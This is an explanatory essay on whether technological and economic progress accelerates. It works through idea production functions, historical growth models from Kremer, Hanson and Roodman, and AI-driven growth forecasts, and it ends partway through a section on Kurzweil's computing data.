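# Is technological progress accelerating, and does compounding discovery make forecasts of rapid change more credible?

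## What does it mean for technological progress to accelerate?

Technological progress is growth in what people can produce with the labour, materials and machines they have. Discoveries help to produce further discoveries. For example, calculus made much of physics possible, and engineers now use computers to design computers. But researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, and the remaining ones take more people, more expensive equipment or longer training. Hardly anyone denies that both effects exist, so the disagreement is about their relative strength. People who expect ever faster progress emphasise the first effect, while those who expect a steady or slowing pace emphasise the second.

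Knowledge can build on itself because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. In *Growth and Ideas*, the economist Charles Jones contrasts a cryptographic method, which any number of people can use at once, with an atom of carbon, which two people cannot. Every later project whose staff know of a discovery can therefore use it, but nonrivalry does not determine how much it helps them.

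The dispute has become more pressing because artificial intelligence may now be speeding up its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report signs from the past year that AI systems accelerate AI research. If they do, forecasts of AI depend partly on the old question of whether discovery in general compounds.

### Larger steps and rising rates

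Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays the same. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

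Growth can be superexponential without being hyperbolic. Suppose a technology improves by 2% a year at first, and this rate rises by 0.1 percentage points each year. After a century, the rate is 12% and the technology is about 1,100 times better than at the start, but the formula gives a finite value at every date.

"Accelerating" can mean that the absolute gains get larger or that the percentage growth rate rises, and people often confuse the two. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since 2% of a large quantity is more than 2% of a small one, but its percentage rate stays constant. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) finds that total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, rises by roughly constant amounts, not by the constant percentages that economists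 usually assume. Because firms invest part of the extra output in more capital, output per person rises more than in proportion to TFP. Philippon's model therefore implies that yearly gains in living standards keep getting larger while their percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

Philippon's finding is disputed. Over long periods, his model is a series of straight lines, with breaks in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, as the essay *Is growth linear, not exponential?* points out. A series of increasingly steep lines can approximate a curve that bends sharply upwards. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, one contributor cites a reanalysis in which exponential curves fit the longer trends better when the models are compared fairly. On that reading, a straight line fits recent data better mainly because of how the models treat random errors. The finding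 still illustrates the difference between larger steps and a rising rate, whichever curve fits best.

Exponential growth never reaches infinity at a particular date, though accounts of runaway progress sometimes suggest that it does. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the expectation of runaway progress to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in the middle of the century, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later built a general law of accelerating returns on the record of computer hardware. Fisher and Severini describe the singularity, in its first sense, as the point where exponential progress nears something like a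 vertical limit. An exponential curve has no such limit, and the date at which it looks nearly vertical depends on the chart's scale. Growth can reach infinity at a particular date only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, which is a much stronger claim about the world.

### The idea production function

Economists express the contest between helpful knowledge and rising difficulty in one equation, the idea production function:

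dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is its rate of increase. R is research effort, which combines researchers, equipment and computing into one quantity. The equation goes back to Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the growth models of the time, a larger research effort led to permanently faster growth, but Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this. In his modified version, long-run growth depends on factors outside the research sector, notably population growth.

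The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the rate of discovery responds to more research effort at the same moment. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times the effort, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Many papers write 1−β, the exponent on A, as φ (phi). It combines the help that existing technology gives to research with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. When β is above 1, the rising difficulty outweighs the help, and constant effort adds less each year. When β is 1, the two cancel out, and constant effort adds the same amount each year. When β is between 0 and 1, existing technology helps on balance, but doubling A less than doubles the yearly addition, so the percentage growth rate falls. When β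 is 0, doubling A doubles the yearly addition, and growth is exponential. Constant effort produces a rising percentage growth rate only when β is negative.

Knowledge therefore helps make knowledge whenever β is below 1, but the growth rate rises only if that help is more than proportional. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. With outside inputs held fixed, growth slows if a 1% rise in A raises the flow of discoveries by less than 1%, stays exponential if it raises the flow by exactly 1%, and accelerates if it raises the flow by more. They call the last case self-sustaining acceleration because it continues without additional researchers or hardware. They call the exponential case a knife-edge because any departure from exactly 1% leads to one of the other two patterns.

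Research effort has changed over most of history, so economists also use a third number, r, the returns to research effort, which equals λ divided by β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate the equation, explains r as the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort once both grow exponentially. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, R^λ × A^(−β). For that rate to stay constant, the push from growing effort (λ times the growth rate of R) must offset the drag from growing difficulty (β times the growth rate of A), so A grows r times as fast as R. If λ is 1 and β is 2, then r is 0.5, and research effort growing 4% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year.

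We therefore can't infer β from the trend in A alone. Steady growth of 2% could come from β = 0 with constant research effort, or from β = 2 with effort that doubles about every 18 years. The two histories of A are identical until effort stops growing in the second case. Likewise, a period of rising growth rates may be due only to a surge in funding.

In the long run, r is also the percentage by which technology improves when cumulative research effort, meaning all effort to date, rises by 1%. If yearly effort is constant, technology's percentage growth slows even when r is above 1, because each year's work adds a smaller percentage to cumulative effort than the year before. The value of r determines whether growth accelerates when better technology itself increases research effort, as it might if AI systems do the research that improves AI.

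### Four curves that start out alike

This example shows how much technological growth depends on β. It assumes that research effort stays constant and that technology starts at A = 1 and initially grows by 2% a year. Only β differs between the rows.

| β | Kind of growth | A after 10 years | A after 50 years | A after 90 years | Growth rate in year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | linear | 1.20 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.0% |
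| 0.5 | faster than linear, slower than exponential | 1.21 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 1.3% |
| 0 | exponential | 1.22 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 2.0% |
| −0.5 | hyperbolic | 1.23 | 4.0 | 100 | 4.0% |

With β = −0.5 the formula is A = 1/(1 − t/100)², where t is the number of years, and A reaches infinity at year 100. The first doubling takes about 29 years, the second 21, the third 15 and the fourth 10. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years. One can take this curve seriously without believing that technology would become infinite, since some limit would intervene first. Cunningham and colleagues also stress that the elasticities can change, so acceleration at one time does not guarantee acceleration later. On this curve, nearly all of the change comes at the end: A is 4 at year 50, 100 at year 90 and 10,000 at year 99.

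The curve with β = 0.5 is the easiest to misread. Over the first 50 years, its yearly steps grow by half, from 0.02 to 0.03, while its percentage growth rate falls by a third. People could therefore cite it to argue either that progress is speeding up or that it is slowing down.

After ten years, though, the highest and lowest curves differ by less than 3%. After twenty they stand at 1.56 and 1.40, so an observer would have to distinguish average growth of 2.2% a year from 1.7%, and real data are seldom clean enough for that. Erdil and colleagues charted the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They found small fluctuations around an upward trend and a jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. In the example, a single jump of a few per cent in the tenth year would be enough to make linear growth look hyperbolic. A short record that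 fits an explosive curve well will usually fit a non-explosive one nearly as well, even though the two curves lead to radically different forecasts for later decades.

### Technology has no natural unit

All this assumes that A can be measured as length can, but technology has no such scale. Progress in chess programs, for example, could be measured by Elo rating, a score calculated from game results, or by the amount of computing a program needs to play at a given level. Suppose, using invented figures, that this amount halves every year and that each halving is worth 50 Elo points. The same progress is then exponential when measured by efficiency, which grows by 100% a year, and linear when measured by rating, which rises by 50 points a year.

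Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that, for a given series X, it may be unclear whether X, its logarithm or its exponential should stand for A in the equation. They propose choosing the version for which exponentially growing research effort eventually leads to exponentially growing technology. This is a sensible rule for fitting the equation, but it means that the choice of unit partly determines the answer. Arguing that a technology "is exponential" because its A grows exponentially would then be close to circular.

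Milder changes of unit matter too. If one analyst measures technology by A and another by A squared, the second finds growth rates twice as high, a β half as large and an r twice as large from the same facts. Whether r is above or below 1 is therefore meaningless until the unit is fixed. Squaring doesn't change the sign of β. Taking logarithms is a more drastic change, since it turns exponential growth into linear growth, but the hyperbolic curve still goes to infinity at year 100.

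The practical remedy is to choose a unit that has its own meaning for the question at hand. For the economy, that unit is usually TFP, which is directly tied to output. But economists can't observe TFP and must infer it from a model. Erdil and colleagues give the example of a model that also accounts for misallocated labour and capital, which leaves less growth for ideas to explain and so yields a lower r. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given capability. "Twice as good" then means needing half the computing. However, the same paper notes that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while capabilities do not, for instance if capabilities had a hard ceiling.

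### Transformative AI and Good's argument

The forecasts considered here mostly concern transformative AI, a term from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Its *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined the term in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers tended to underestimate how large a change this meant, so Muehlhauser's later *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A technology on the scale of the so-called second and third industrial revolutions would fall well short of being transformative.

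The definition gives a sense of size but no test. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that it remains far from obvious what it would take for advances in AI to cause a change of that order. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal later set a measurable threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as TFP growth of at least three to five times its historical average. The threshold applies to the percentage growth rate, so larger absolute steps alone would not meet it. Of the four curves above, only the hyperbolic one qualifies, passing three times its initial rate in year 67 and five times in year 80. A single lasting jump to a high enough constant rate would also qualify, so transformative AI in this sense does not require growth that keeps accelerating.

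By 1959, the statistician I. J. Good had described the idea that AI in particular might set off such acceleration, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

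Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. If each generation takes a year to design and gains half as much as the one before, machines keep improving forever, but their total improvement never exceeds twice the first year's gain. Cunningham and colleagues argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input becomes a bottleneck. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, while others use it for AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

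## Has economic growth sped up over the long run of history?

World output now grows by about 3% a year, while for most of the past ten thousand years it grew by a small fraction of 1%. According to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Hardly anyone disputes that growth is faster than it was in antiquity, but there is disagreement over whether one compounding process kept speeding it up throughout or whether it jumped once or twice for separate reasons. If a single process did compound for millennia, it might do so again, so it matters what drove it and why it stopped.

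### How people and ideas fed each other

The usual explanation for continuous acceleration is a loop between population and technology. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) expresses this loop in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

In the model, output equals A × p^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is about two-thirds. Because land is fixed, doubling the population less than doubles output, so each person gets less. Kremer also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows when income per person is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Population therefore settles at the number that current technology can just support. With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

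The other half of the loop concerns invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use the result because ideas are nonrival. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people. Since population grows three times as fast as technology, its growth rate is proportional to its own size too:

dp/dt = c × p²

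Exponential growth would have c × p on the right. The extra p means that a population twice as large also grows at twice the percentage rate. The equation is easiest to solve for 1/p, which falls by the same amount, c, every year. Starting from a population p₀, this gives

p = 1/(1/p₀ − ct)

which is a hyperbola that reaches infinity when t = 1/(c × p₀). Suppose that 1 billion people grow by 0.5% a year and 2 billion by 1%, which is close to what Kremer's data show. The first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50 and the one after that 25, so the formula reaches infinity after 200 years.

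This simple version sets λ = 1 and β = 0 in the idea production function. With constant research effort, those values would give only exponential growth. Growth is hyperbolic here because better technology feeds more potential inventors, which increases research effort. Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. In Kremer's general version, the growth rate of population is proportional to p raised to the power λ − β(1−α), so growth accelerates whenever that power is positive. If λ is 1 and α is two-thirds, this holds for any β below 3, or equivalently, for returns to research effort, r, above one-third.

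Kremer also considered whether the growth of knowledge might have accelerated regardless of population. To match the population record, β would then have to be about −3, which means that doubling the level of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology did double after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anything like that much. He argues that any negative β is implausible, because growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century but did not keep rising at an increasing pace in the twentieth. If the ancient acceleration was real, it is therefore evidence that more inventors speed up discovery, but not that discoveries speed up further discovery when the number of inventors is fixed.

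### The population record and the isolated lands

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was growing by 2% a year. Across 37 periods, the annual growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, that share fell to 62%.

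A correlation over time can't show that more people produce more ideas, since many other things increased along with population. Kremer therefore used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If these regions began with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land, the larger ones should have advanced faster. He compared their levels of development as of about 1500, just after Columbus's voyage restored contact.

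| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, but they had boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

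That figure assumes every ordering would be equally likely if population had no effect, which overstates the evidence for the model. A large landmass also has more climates and more wild species to domesticate, so its size could help for reasons unrelated to the number of inventors. The model also fits the quantities less well than the ranking. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. The comparison is decent evidence that population helped technology advance, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

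### Infinity on Friday the thirteenth

Kremer's test came after a much more notorious attempt to fit a curve to world population. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science*, fitted to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. It divided 179 billion by the number of years left until population became infinite, with the years raised to the power 0.99. The best-fitting date for that was Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported the forecast under the heading "Squeezed to Death", the fate von Foerster and his colleagues foresaw for people whom technology had saved from starving. Kremer presumes that they meant the date as a joke, although they used it to argue for limiting births.

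The formula held up well for more than thirty years. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to that date. Population then quickly fell behind. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and roughly 205 billion for the start of 2026. On 13 November 2026, when the formula gives no finite number, the world will have about 8.3 billion people.

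The slowdown appeared in the growth rates before it appeared in the totals. To stay on the curve, population had to grow by an average of 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. In Kremer's table, the actual rates were 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. Because population grew faster than the curve required in the 1960s, the total stayed above the curve for some twenty years after the acceleration had ended. A forecast can therefore match the data for decades after the process behind it has stopped.

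Kremer's fuller model explains the break in the curve, which neither famine nor crowding caused, by adding a limit on how fast human populations can grow. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person rose above subsistence. At low incomes, extra income had meant more surviving children, but at higher incomes fertility falls. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including the higher value of parents' time and the spread of education. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, which removed the link from output to population in the feedback loop. Davidson dates this demographic transition to about 1880, apparently referring to the leading economies, since world population growth did not peak until the 1960s.

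The data never fixed the date very firmly. *End of the world in 2026?*, a later re-examination, uses an adjustable version of the formula and finds that a curve with a slightly higher exponent, reaching infinity around 2100, fits the data reasonably well.

### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson modelled economic history as a series of steady exponential modes, each much faster than the one before, rather than as a single accelerating curve. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and shows up in total output only once it has become large. His data came mainly from DeLong (1998), who estimated ancient world output from population estimates. Hanson's preferred version has three modes.

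| Mode | Doubling time of output | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The world economy has never sustained the 6.3-year doubling time that Hanson's model gives for industry. When Hanson wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years. In his model, the change from farming to industry is very gradual, so growth was still rising toward the full industrial rate.

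This model missed the actual data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, missed by 10%. The comparison somewhat favors the modes, because their equation has more adjustable numbers. Hanson also checked what his method would have predicted from data ending in 1900. A variant with four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. It also implies growth of about 5.5% a year at the midpoint of the transition in 2020, well above the actual rate of about 3%.

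Each new mode had grown roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as its predecessor, and Hanson calculated that another jump of that size would make output double about every two weeks. A later version of the paper, Hanson (2000), gives the new doubling time in days. He thought such a transition likely within a century, if faster modes are possible at all. He based this extrapolation on three ratios, one of which compares early human economies with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, so it doesn't justify much confidence in either the date or the speed.

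*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) returns to the smooth curve but adds continual random shocks. In its model, the growth rate of output is proportional to output raised to a power B. A shock such as a plague or a lucky century changes the size of the economy, and therefore its later growth, so the model assigns probabilities to a range of possible futures. For world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. The fitted curve, if extended forward, reaches infinity by 2047.

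Roodman takes the model as a reason to give extreme outcomes more weight, but he doesn't offer 2047 as a prediction. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he reports that the model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gives a p-value of about 0.1 for output as high as it was in 1820. He concedes that growth may have accelerated in episodes, that those episodes may all be over, and that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument. Still, he argues that even someone who expects stagnation should allow some chance that the accelerating model is right, and that a small chance is enough to raise the odds of enormous growth.

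The post he was commenting on, Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), challenges the evidence for a smooth curve. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. That undermines popular versions of the story such as *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, a 2019 blog post which claims that even an ancient Egyptian economist could have projected infinite growth for about our own time. Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700 and estimated B at between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, the value for exponential growth, so the figures do not rule out merely exponential growth until the early modern period. He thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a smooth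 curve. He also doubts that invention drove most of the growth in farming societies, where people cleared new land and spread existing crops and animals.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted much of the complaint about the data but drew a weaker conclusion from it. He points out that if population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point before industrialization. But he adds that if the ancient estimate is off by enough that population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which is much more plausible. Whether the record shows any acceleration between the rise of farming and the early modern period therefore depends on a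 single uncertain estimate, the population around the year 0.

Christiano also argues on grounds of simplicity, since a model with three separate exponentials can be made to fit almost anything. He adds that growth after 1500, where the data are better, rose over centuries rather than all at once. Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same gradual rise, and that the unusual arrival of American crops such as maize and potatoes in the Old World probably increased population early in the period. He also thinks that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ too deeply for one equation to describe all three.

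Garfinkel makes the stronger argument about the ancient record, which is too weak to distinguish noisy hyperbolic growth from growth that sped up in a few steps. His case for steps is weaker, since it relies on historians' narratives that he himself describes as resting on evidence that is "far from great". *A note on historical economic growth* still considers accelerating growth a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the past. The choice between the two matters less for forecasting than one might expect, because steps can recur. Hanson's model, the only quantitative model of steps, points to a more abrupt change than the smooth curve does. Christiano says that his own reading of history comes to "maybe, maybe not", and that none of Garfinkel's points would change it.

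### Growth at the frontier since 1950

Economists measure progress at the technological frontier by output per person in the richest countries, usually the United States. Poorer countries can grow faster for a time by adopting existing technology, so their growth is a weaker measure of the pace of discovery. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Davidson sees no sign of a speed-up, and if anything a slowdown in recent data. Over the past 80 years this growth has been constant at best, although the number of researchers rose exponentially.

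Growth in world output has also fallen far behind its long-run accelerating trend over the last half-century, according to *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects for AI. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles twice in 47 years. With Roodman's exponent B at 0.55, those two doublings should have raised its growth rate to about 6.4%, but no such increase has occurred.

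How much weight the decades since 1950 deserve depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of world output. Seventy years are a small part of ten thousand, but output has doubled several times since 1950, whereas a single doubling took many centuries in the farming era. If growth accelerates with each doubling, as the hyperbolic models assume, recent decades are among the most informative in the record, and they are strong evidence against a curve that rises to infinity regardless of circumstances.

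Recent steady growth does not count against the feedback loop between population and technology, because in Kremer's model growth stops accelerating once people respond to wealth by having fewer children. Davidson gives about 75% probability that the recent record is explained by models like Jones's, in which steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers. He expects that number to grow more slowly this century because population growth is falling. Under these models, economic growth would then gradually slow.

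### Could AI close the loop again?

In his report, Davidson considers what would happen if AI systems could substitute very effectively for human labour, both in producing goods and in research. Higher output would pay for more AI systems, these would produce more ideas, and the ideas would raise output again. People used to play the same part in this loop, when higher output led to more births. Growth was superexponential under the old loop, so Davidson argues that we should by default expect the same of the new one. He finds it plausible, though far from certain, that AI could push the growth of world output above 30% a year by 2100. The economists in the most comprehensive survey he found instead expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average, with a 90% chance that the rate stays below 5%. However, the survey gave them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention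 AI.

History partly supports this argument. Evidence from the isolated lands suggests that more inventors bring faster progress, and the demographic transition offers a specific reason why acceleration ended that need not apply to machines. A century of steady growth is therefore weaker evidence against future acceleration than it first appears, because extra output did not lead to proportionally more researchers during that time. But if Garfinkel is right that most growth before industry came from clearing land and spreading crops, the old loop never drove invention strongly, and we should expect less from restoring it.

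Historical evidence can't establish whether AI will be able to replace researchers, and everything else depends on that premise. It also doesn't provide the numbers for the new loop. Under Malthusian conditions, a 1% gain in technology fed about 3% more people, which is why acceleration required an r of only one-third. How much additional AI research a 1% gain would make possible depends on the price of chips and electricity, and on any tasks that still need a human. If those tasks hold up the rest of the work, the loop will stay open, much as it has since fertility began to fall. If they don't, the loop could run much faster than before, because human populations have never grown by more than a few per cent a year, while computer hardware, as Hanson noted, had been doubling every one to two years for decades.

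## Do individual technologies improve at an accelerating rate?

National output combines thousands of technologies, so steady overall growth could hide some that are speeding up and others that have stalled. Computing is the usual example of acceleration. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued from this example that technology as a whole advances at an ever faster rate.

Kurzweil starts with single methods, such as making computers faster by shrinking transistors. Each method follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off as it nears its limits. A new method then takes over. People design it with tools the old one gave them, so the next cycle is faster. Kurzweil later called the result "a cascade of S-curves", as quoted by Fisher and Severini, with each curve steeper than the one before. He adds that cheaper technology attracts more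 money for improving it, so the growth rate also grows exponentially.

Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the pace of technical change was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore produce about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A pace that doubles every decade is growing exponentially at a constant rate of about 7% a year, and a century of that growth already yields some 15,000 years' worth of progress. He also claims that the doubling time is shrinking, which needs separate evidence.

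### Milestones chosen in hindsight

Part of his evidence is a list of milestones with shorter and shorter gaps between them. The first steps of life took billions of years, and *Homo sapiens* developed over hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a major shift took a century or two, and by 2001 it took only a few years, as with the World Wide Web, his latest example.

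People who draw up such lists of milestones in hindsight tend to crowd them towards the present. Fire counts as one milestone, although people may have needed many discoveries to keep it, carry it and light it. The Web gets its own entry about a decade after its invention, too early to know whether it is as important as fire. Suppose a historian picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is then a tenth as long as the one before, so major events seem to come faster and faster up to the historian's own time. A historian who used the same rule in 1700 would have seen the same acceleration leading up to 1700.

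The growth of world output shows that the pace of change hasn't been constant. But the milestones can't establish a law of acceleration unless someone fixes the criterion for a milestone beforehand and applies it equally to every period. Measurements of cost and performance are a better test.

### Does a successor always arrive?

S-curves are the most widely used growth curves in technology forecasting, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). Whether an S-curve appears depends partly on how narrowly the forecaster defines the technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), from engineer Christopher Magee's research group, tracks the best performance achieved to date across a whole field rather than the performance of individual products or companies. On this measure, short stretches may look like S-curves, but the long-run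 trend is roughly exponential. For example, one earlier study found that the performance of optical chipmaking equipment levelled off only temporarily.

Magee's group therefore supports Kurzweil's point about new methods replacing old ones, since new methods often do keep a field improving after old ones reach their limits. But the group's equation has each field improving at a constant percentage rate. New methods that only maintain that rate would produce steady exponential growth, while Kurzweil's argument requires each one to raise it.

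In some fields, no successor takes over. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, from The Technium, recounts how the US Air Force plotted the progress of aircraft in the early 1950s to decide which planes to fund. Speeds were rising quickly then. A British Gloster Meteor set a record of 976 km/h in 1945, and an American SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, an average rise of about 4% a year. No jet has officially beaten the SR-71 since, though another fifty years at that rate would have brought the record to about 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, and today's airliners fly at less than half its speed.

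Engineers had a faster method, since rockets had reached orbit by 1957, but few customers would pay for the fuel and accept the noise. So a successor must be worth buying as well as technically possible. Flying has kept getting safer and cheaper, which a defender of Kurzweil could cite as continued progress. But if we may switch measures whenever one stalls, no evidence could count against his law.

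### Moore's law and Wright's law

The best-known steady trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later head of the chip maker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Researchers now use the name for any steady fall in a technology's cost by a constant percentage per year. Chip makers sustained the original trend with growing research effort, so it doesn't show what constant effort would have achieved.

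Wright's law links cost to experience instead of time. In 1936, Theodore Wright used the costs of building airplanes to propose that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20 and the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80, the 4,000th costs $64 and the 8,000th costs about $51. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing, but lower prices also increase sales, so falling costs may cause some of the growth in production.

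If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling amounts to about 7% a year, and Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found this pattern across 62 technologies, because production had usually grown roughly exponentially while costs fell. The laws differ only when the growth of production changes. If cumulative production starts doubling every year and a half, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by about 14% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7%. If yearly production stays constant, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more and more slowly.

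Learning by doing is a case of progress that builds on itself, but it doesn't make progress accelerate. Under Wright's law, the yearly percentage fall in cost rises only while cumulative production grows at a rising percentage rate. No industry can sustain that for long, because its market is finite.

### How much the rates differ

Technologies improve at very different rates. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated the rates for 66 technologies. The table shows some of their estimates, converted into yearly falls in cost after inflation.

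| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 4% | 17 years |
| US milk | 2% | 35 years |

Some costs did not fall. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a long-run trend, and nuclear electricity in the United States became two to three times as expensive.

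Cost data don't support the claim, common in popular books, that exponential progress is a special property of information technology. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the AI research institute MIRI, quotes one book that puts medicine "on an exponential trajectory" because it has become an information technology. It also cites *The Second Machine Age*, which says batteries have improved more slowly because they are chemical devices. But most of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond found to be improving are chemicals, and their costs also fell roughly exponentially, though much more slowly than those of computer hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it can't show whether those trends lasted.

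A technology can also improve quickly without its rate of improvement rising. Solar modules cost about 2,330 times as much per watt in 1956 as in 2013, a larger total fall than for almost any other product. Yet Farmer and Lafond's figures imply that the price fell by more than 15% a year before 1980 and by only about 10% a year afterwards.

### The evidence for a rising rate

Kurzweil's evidence is the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his account, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 (26% growth a year), every two years between 1950 and 1966 (41%), and every year by 2001 (100%).

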